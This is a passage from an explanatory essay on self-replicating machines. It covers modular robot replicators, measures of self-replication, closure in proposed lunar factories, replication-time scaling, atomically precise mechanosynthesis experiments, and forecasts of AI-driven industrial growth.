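The Cornell group used evolution differently, to design replicators. *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* (2007) describes the use of a genetic algorithm, a computer search that repeatedly varies and selects candidate designs. The algorithm first looked for flat shapes that could pick up modules and put them in the right places, then for a sequence of movements that would make each shape build a replica. It found three different robots that could copy themselves completely. Only the designs evolved, and the robots were supposed to make exact copies. The search was still too difficult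 for three-dimensional robots, so the group worked out their movements by hand. A dispenser supplied these robots with cubes that weighed 625 grams each.

Zykov proposed carrying spare cubes on long space missions. If an unexpected problem arose, an onboard computer could evolve a suitable body, and robots already on the ship would build it. *MIT researchers build swarms of assembling robots* (Wessling, 2022) describes later robots made of the same components as the structures they build. This work brought MIT closer to a self-replicating system but had not yet produced one.

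### Frog cells and robotic budding

Living cells can also serve as ready-made parts. In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported that small clusters of frog cells could replicate by pushing loose cells into piles, which developed into new moving clusters. The parent clusters gather the loose cells, but each cell already has its own genome and metabolism. In *Robotic Budding* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues contrast this result with electromechanical robots, which have achieved physical reproduction mostly in simulation or in carefully arranged surroundings.

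Zhang, Lipson and colleagues tried to make robots that copy themselves from scattered modules. Each module has two rigid triangular halves connected by two motorized joints, along with a battery, a small computer and five magnets at each end. Either end can attach to either end of another module. Three modules make a robot that the group calls a trilobite, and five make a seal.

To copy the seal, a human operator watches the robot and steers it with commands to step forward, turn left or turn right. The robot moves up to a loose module until their magnets connect, then goes on to the next. Once it has captured five flat modules, they fold into the shape of a second seal. A programmed sequence then makes the two bodies pull against each other until they separate.

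The group calls this budding because all five original modules stay in the parent and all five new ones go to the offspring. They define an index of budding as the number of original modules in the parent plus the number of new modules in the offspring, divided by the total number of modules. For the seal, the index is (5 + 5)/10 = 1. For the Cornell robot, which starts its copy with one of its own cubes, it would be (3 + 3)/8 = 0.75 if no other original cube ended up in the copy.

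The new robot carries its own power and collects parts from scattered positions, neither of which the cubes could do. But it lacks the cubes' onboard control. The operator decides where it goes and judges by eye whether a module has attached. Zhang and colleagues report one success with each shape and have not yet tested whether an offspring can make a copy. This is weaker evidence of autonomous replication than the LEGO robot's 20 trials and fertile copies.

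### How much of the work does the replicator do?

Chirikjian raised the main objection to such machines when the cubes appeared. Weiss reported in *Science News* that Chirikjian faulted the Cornell group for assembling complex materials in a trivial way, and would have been more impressed by a robot that turned simple parts into a complex result. Sipper saw the same limitation but thought the approach "opens up nice avenues." The objection also applies to Chirikjian's own LEGO robot, which was given a controller that already worked. His group later tried to answer it in *Robotic Self-Replication* (Lee and Chirikjian, 2007) by building a robot that copies itself from six simpler subsystems.

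In *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, Chirikjian treats the difference between robots and bacteria as one of degree, and measures it with a ratio:

degree of self-replication = complexity of the whole system / complexity of a part.

If the parts differ, he recommends using the most complex one. Complexity can mean the number of solid pieces, the energy needed to make something, or the length of the program that produces it.

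Kiju Lee, Matthew Moses and Chirikjian had proposed a more elaborate measure in 2008. As Jones and Straub (2017), in *Concepts for 3D Printing-Based Self-Replicating Robot Command and Coordination Techniques*, present it, the formula is

D = (C_min / C_max) × (C_total / C_ave) × (1 / C_ave),

where the four values are the complexity of the simplest module, of the most complex module, of all modules together, and of the average module. The first factor lowers the score when one module is much more complex than the others. The second rewards having many modules, and the third rewards simple ones.

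Suppose that three robots each have a total complexity of 40, counted in solid pieces, but receive their parts in different forms.

| Parts supplied | Simple ratio | Lee, Moses and Chirikjian's measure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 single pieces | 40/1 = 40 | 1 × 40 × 1 = 40 |
| 4 modules of 10 pieces each | 40/10 = 4 | 1 × 4 × 1/10 = 0.4 |
| 1 module of 31 pieces and 9 single pieces | 40/31 = 1.3 | 1/31 × 10 × 1/4 = 0.08 |

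Both measures rank the robots in the same order, and in both, a single complicated part, such as a microprocessor, can ruin the score of a robot whose other parts are simple. Unlike the simple ratio, the second measure depends on the unit of complexity because of its last factor, so two laboratories can compare their scores on it only if they count complexity in the same way.

If a robot's complexity is just the sum of its parts' complexity, the simple ratio cannot exceed the number of parts. Penrose's two columns would score at most 2, the LEGO robot and the Cornell robot at most 4, and the seal at most 5. Chirikjian suggests ratios of tens or hundreds for existing robots and perhaps millions for a bacterium, counting molecules such as amino acids as its parts. His figure for robots seems high for these machines unless complexity also includes the way parts work together. He argues that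 it should, since gears assembled into a transmission can do things that loose gears cannot.

In *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* (2009), Bryant Adams and Lipson took a different approach, comparing what happens in an environment with and without the replicator. If its presence leads to many more similar things later, its self-replicability is high. This value depends on both the replicator and its environment. A snowshoe hare replicates well in a northern forest, poorly in a desert and not at all in deep space.

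Adams and Lipson designed this measure not to depend on which machine does the work. They imagine a robot of type A that builds two robots of type B and converts one of them into type C, which then converts the other B into an A. No robot has directly built another of its own type, but there is now one more A, so replication has occurred. They expect trivial cases, such as a factory that copies anything put into it, to be recognizable by their low values over time.

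Their measure therefore doesn't answer Chirikjian's objection. Loose cubes on a table don't stack themselves, so the Cornell robot does affect how many such robots there will be, even though the cubes arrive finished. Chirikjian's ratio better measures how far a machine is from building itself out of simple materials. It leaves out the disorder of the supply, which he treats separately. Penrose's and Griffith's shaken parts are more disordered than cubes at a feeding point, which makes them harder to work with.

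Raising the ratio is difficult because a more complex system can usually handle simpler inputs but also has more to reproduce. In Chirikjian's example, a robot that makes its own parts with a high-energy laser has to make another laser or get one from outside.

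## Could a machine copy itself from raw materials?

Every machine that has copied itself so far started from parts made by people. To start from rock or soil, a replicator would need something close to full closure, the ability to supply everything its copy requires. Freitas and Merkle argue that full closure breaks no known law of physics or logic. Von Neumann had already shown that a machine can assemble a copy of itself when the parts are available. The remaining question is whether a set of machines can also make all of its own parts.

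### The argument from industry

Freitas and Merkle's main evidence is that American factories, taken together, already make more factories. An obvious objection is that these factories need people to run them and would soon stop without new generations of workers. Freitas and Merkle reply that medicine might one day abolish aging, and then a workforce that never had children could run the factories indefinitely. They also argue that a system that produces all its own structure is self-replicating, whoever controls it.

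The first reply depends on a technology that doesn't exist, and it leaves the workers in place. The second is fair as a matter of definition, but besides controlling a factory, workers carry, fit, inspect and repair things, and in 2004 no set of machines could do all of that. The example shows that a system can make all of its own parts if it is as large as a national economy and has people in it. Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on the NASA study of lunar factories, conceded that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

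Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, took in iron ore, limestone, coal and rubber, made its own steel, glass, tires and engines, and turned out finished cars. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly 100% closure in the manufacture of automobiles, but to be a replicator it would have had to build another River Rouge complex.

### Closing the gaps

The 1980 NASA study turned closure into a design procedure. Engineers ask whether the factory can make all of its parts, in sufficient numbers and fast enough. If not, they add a machine. The new machine's own parts may create new gaps, so they repeat the process until no gaps remain, then go through the design again to remove surplus capacity. Freitas and Merkle compare this to writing a sentence that correctly states how many of each letter it contains, where every correction changes the count.

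Whether the process ever ends depends on an average. Suppose that making each part requires m further parts that were not on the list before. If m is less than 1, a list of N parts grows to

N + Nm + Nm² + … = N/(1 − m),

and the design can close. At m = 0.5 the list doubles, and at m = 0.9 it grows tenfold. If m is 1 or more, the list grows forever. Freitas and Zachary state the rule without estimating m for a real factory.

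They did calculate closure for chemical elements. The amount of lunar soil that a factory must process to get enough of element n, per kilogram of new factory, is

R_n = O_n / (E_n × I_n),

where O_n is the element's share of the factory, I_n is its share of the soil, and E_n is the fraction that processing recovers, which they assumed to be 93%. An element that makes up 1% of the factory and 0.1% of the soil requires about 11 kilograms of soil. If the factory extracts all the elements from the same soil, the one with the highest R_n sets the total.

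| Assumed composition of the factory | Number of elements | Soil needed per kilogram of factory |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used by US industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Average nonfuel materials that people consume | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The lunar factory's own design | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would supply more than 90% of the material. Because supplying the last few percent is so expensive, Freitas and Zachary thought importing 5% to 10% from Earth might be cheaper. Their calculation covers only the supply of elements, not how to turn them into motors and computers.

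Both the book and the 1981 paper also give figures of 90% to 96% closure. These come from preliminary studies of space factories that would make specific products, such as solar cells, rather than copies of themselves. Friedman pointed out that at 96% closure, a project would need to launch only 1/25 as much material. But the figures don't show how close a replicator could get to full closure, since a solar cell is much simpler than the factory that makes it.

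The missing 4% to 10% also includes some of the hardest things to make, such as ball bearings, precision instruments and microchips. Chips are the usual vitamin part because importing them would add almost nothing to the freight, while a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it, by Freitas and Merkle's estimate.

### Size and speed

Even a factory with full closure might copy itself too slowly to be useful. Freitas and Merkle plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial replicators, some built and some only proposed. Their trendline is

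t = 1.78 × 10^7 × M^(1/4),

with t in seconds and M in kilograms. It gives about 53 minutes for a bacterium weighing 10^-15 kg and almost seven months for a replicator weighing one kilogram. A replicator 10,000 times heavier takes ten times as long.

Three designs for large replicators provide a check on the formula. NASA's lunar factory would begin as a 100-ton "seed". Its robots would melt soil into a floor of basalt slabs, mine the surrounding ground and supply the material to chemical plants. Other machines would make parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. Freitas had earlier designed a space probe that would copy itself in other solar systems. Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed much smaller machines, called auxons, that would multiply into a large colony.

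| Design | Mass | Designers' estimate | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA lunar factory | 100 tons | 1 year | 10 years |
| Freitas's probe | 443 tons | 53.7 years | 15 years |
| Lackner and Wendt's auxons | 20 kg | 1.2 × 10^7 s (4.6 months) | 3.8 × 10^7 s (14 months) |

Freitas and Merkle consider all three close to the trendline. That is true on a chart spanning nearly 20 orders of magnitude in mass, but the lunar factory is ten times faster than the formula predicts and the probe is nearly four times slower. The designers' figures are estimates for unbuilt machines. Freitas and Zachary call the lunar factory's 100 tons and one year "trial" values, and they chose the mass partly because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much. They calculated that the factory could produce about a million tons a year after a decade if all the existing machinery cooperated on each new unit.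 Doubling yearly, after a year for setting up, would give only about 51,000 tons.

The formula may not apply to machines. Its quarter power comes from biology, where branching networks such as blood vessels supply the body. Freitas and Merkle note that engines and electric motors follow a one-third power, and they leave the question open. Over 20 orders of magnitude in mass, the two rules differ by a factor of about 50. Replication time also depends on the inputs, which helps explain why the LEGO robot needed only 135 seconds.

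Freitas and Merkle used the trend to explain why nobody had built a large replicator. If a factory takes between a month and a year to copy itself, the twenty doublings that multiply it a millionfold take roughly 2 to 20 years. The owner has to pay skilled operators throughout and may end up with an obsolete factory, while venture investors want their money back in three to five years. A nanoscale replicator that copied itself in 1,000 seconds would finish twenty doublings in 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. (The book prints 200,000 seconds, a slip that understates its own case.)

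This comparison is too favorable to small machines. A million copies of Freitas and Merkle's own assembler would weigh about four micrograms, and growing from one assembler to a kilogram of them would take 48 doublings. At 1,000 seconds per doubling, that would take only 13 hours, but they did not expect their assembler to be so fast. They wrote that it would have to speed up at least a thousandfold to match living things. By their formula, a living thing of the same mass would take about 75 minutes to copy itself, so the assembler would take about seven weeks, and 48 doublings would take nearly seven years.

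Freitas had another reason to favor small machines, his 1996 Efficient Replicator Scaling Conjecture. As Freitas and Merkle present it, the conjecture is that a replicator works most efficiently with inputs about the size of its own parts. A robot with centimeter-sized parts wastes time if it must assemble them from millimeter-sized pieces or cut them from large blocks. If the conjecture is correct, the best machine for building from atoms has molecule-sized parts. Ordinary industry is a partial counterexample, since a blast furnace separates iron from ore by the ton without handling atoms individually.

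### Printers that print their own parts

RepRap, an open-source 3D printer designed to make parts for more printers, is the best-known attempt to raise closure with cheap equipment. Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 3)* rates it as about a quarter of a self-replicating machine, because it makes about half of its own parts and making parts is about half of the problem. The other half is assembly, which a person still has to do. Both estimates are rough, and the parts RepRap can't print include the motors and electronics, which are much harder to make than plastic brackets.

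The same article explains why replicators are awkward to design. Engineers normally start by specifying what a machine must produce, but a replicator must produce itself, so its specification isn't complete until its design is. Most published designs either start from complicated ready-made parts, which leaves the machine little to do, or start from natural materials and become extremely complex. As a compromise, the article suggests starting with a printer, a milling machine to finish surfaces and a pair of remotely operated arms, then seeing how close they come to replication and improving them.

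*The Next Evolution*, a later chapter of Taylor and Dorin's 2020 history, distinguishes production closure, where a machine can make all its components, from material closure, where it can collect all its raw materials from its surroundings. The chapter treats 3D printing as progress toward production closure but calls a physical manufacturing replicator with full material closure "a distant dream". Such a machine would also have to repair itself and clear away its waste. No one appears to have built one since.

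### Molecular assemblers

Molecular assemblers would start from simple molecules, and scientists have long disputed whether they could work. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that investigated the subject, lists the physicist Richard Jones, the Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley and the Royal Society among Drexler's critics. In his best-known objections, Smalley argued that manipulators made of atoms would be too bulky to control every atom in a reaction ("fat fingers") and that the atoms would stick to them ("sticky fingers"). Drexler told Open Philanthropy that the criticisms rested on misunderstandings, and that he was not proposing a universal assembler able to make any possible object. He and his allies also pointed out that enzymes build molecules precisely without such manipulators.

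Experiments at CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company, bear on this dispute. An ordinary scanning tunneling microscope maps a surface by moving a sharp tip over it and measuring a tiny current. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), including Freitas and Merkle, reversed this arrangement in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. Their probe ends in a flat patch of silicon, and tall molecules standing on the surface below serve as the sharp tips. Each molecule can both image the probe and react with it. They removed a single chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials by bringing a molecule up to the probe and withdrawing it, with no voltage applied.

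Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used the same method to add carbon in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026). They removed two hydrogen atoms from the silicon to create a reactive site, then brought up a molecule carrying a pair of carbon atoms. The pair bonded to the silicon and stayed there when they withdrew the molecule. They placed nine pairs in the shape of an X and extended other pairs into chains of four atoms.

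For this reaction, one molecule and a prepared site gave enough control, so fat fingers were not an obstacle. Stickiness was a difficulty, because the carbon has to detach from the tool and stay on the silicon, and the two bonds are calculated to be almost equally strong. On bare silicon, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, transferred carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, or 54%. Cowie and colleagues' prepared sites raised the success rate to 93%. Blue and colleagues also redesigned the tool to hold its carbon more tightly by replacing a germanium atom with carbon and shortening the legs. The new tool pulled a silicon atom off the surface in all 163 trials.

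These success rates are high for single steps but low for manufacturing. Cowie and colleagues built an eight-carbon pattern in four steps, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%, so all four would succeed about 70% of the time. A robot arm that Drexler designed for molecular manufacturing would contain about 4 million atoms. Without error correction, a machine placing them two at a time would need an error rate of about one in three million per step to have an even chance of making no mistakes. Blue and colleagues made a start on error correction by removing stray silicon atoms. Drexler's arm would also place a million atoms per second. Cowie and colleagues worked at 4 degrees above absolute zero and took a new image after each small change in depth.

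Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* notes that the experiments do not amount to a molecular assembler. They are even further from a replicator, since the microscope cannot make another microscope or the molecules it uses as tools. But they fit Freitas and Merkle's expectation that the first simple assembler would be a large, slow instrument, perhaps a modified scanning probe microscope.

### Would replicators come before AI?

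Freitas and Merkle thought engineers could probably build basic multifunctional replicators "long before" an artificial intelligence. By their estimates, a replicator's description takes at most 10^12 bits, while a brain stores 10^13 to 10^15 bits if each synapse holds about one bit. They expected medical nanorobots to need between 10^3 and 10^9 operations per second, compared with 10^13 to 10^15 for human-level computing. They also noted that replicators existed on Earth billions of years before human-level intelligence.

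The forecast now looks wrong. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reports that AI systems are producing original proofs on long-standing mathematical problems and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. No one has yet built a multifunctional replicator that can copy itself from simple materials. Binder does not think current systems are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI able to do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. If only AGI counts, replicators could still come first, but it is hard to see how they could come long before AGI.

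Even when measured in bits, the comparison was less clear than Freitas and Merkle suggested. They report in a footnote that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought a mind might fit on a 700-megabyte CD, which holds 5.6 billion bits. Freitas and Zachary had estimated that describing the lunar factory would take 272 billion bits.

The larger mistake was to ignore how hard manufacturing is. A computer virus can be a few kilobytes long because the computer supplies everything else it needs. AI developers could likewise buy chips from an existing industry, while anyone building a raw-material replicator has to reproduce that industry or do without it. The comparison with evolution is weak for a similar reason, since natural selection needed replicators before it could produce intelligence and engineers do not.

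### An economy that copies itself

AI may instead come first and make large-scale replication practical. Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), asks how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. He uses US government tables from 2017 that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with records of their equipment. He replaces the workers with robots and chips, then uses a method of von Neumann's to find the system's maximum growth rate.

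Binder finds that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months. Doubling now takes decades, mainly because there would be nobody to staff the additional factories.

This is Freitas and Merkle's argument from industry without the human workers. It would answer the objection about workers if AI can replace them. Binder argues that the hardware is already good enough, since people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. That shows what robot arms can do under human control, but not that AI can control them equally well in every trade.

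His result also shows that the mass formula is a poor guide to how fast whole economies grow. For a billion tons of machinery, the formula predicts a replication time of more than 560 years. An economy can grow much faster because each new machine starts work before the rest of the economy has been copied.

Binder expects overall production to take several years, not one, to double for the first time after AGI arrives, because there are few robots today and the machine tools for making more are scarce. He doubts that a few hard-to-automate tasks would stop the growth. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short.

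Some researchers expect even faster growth, because AI could first compress a century of technical progress into a decade. Better-designed robots and factories might then double in months, and eventually in weeks or days. Fruit flies show that such speeds are physically possible, since they can double their biomass in less than a week under ideal conditions. But fruit flies eat sugars and proteins made by other organisms, while an industrial economy has to start from ore.
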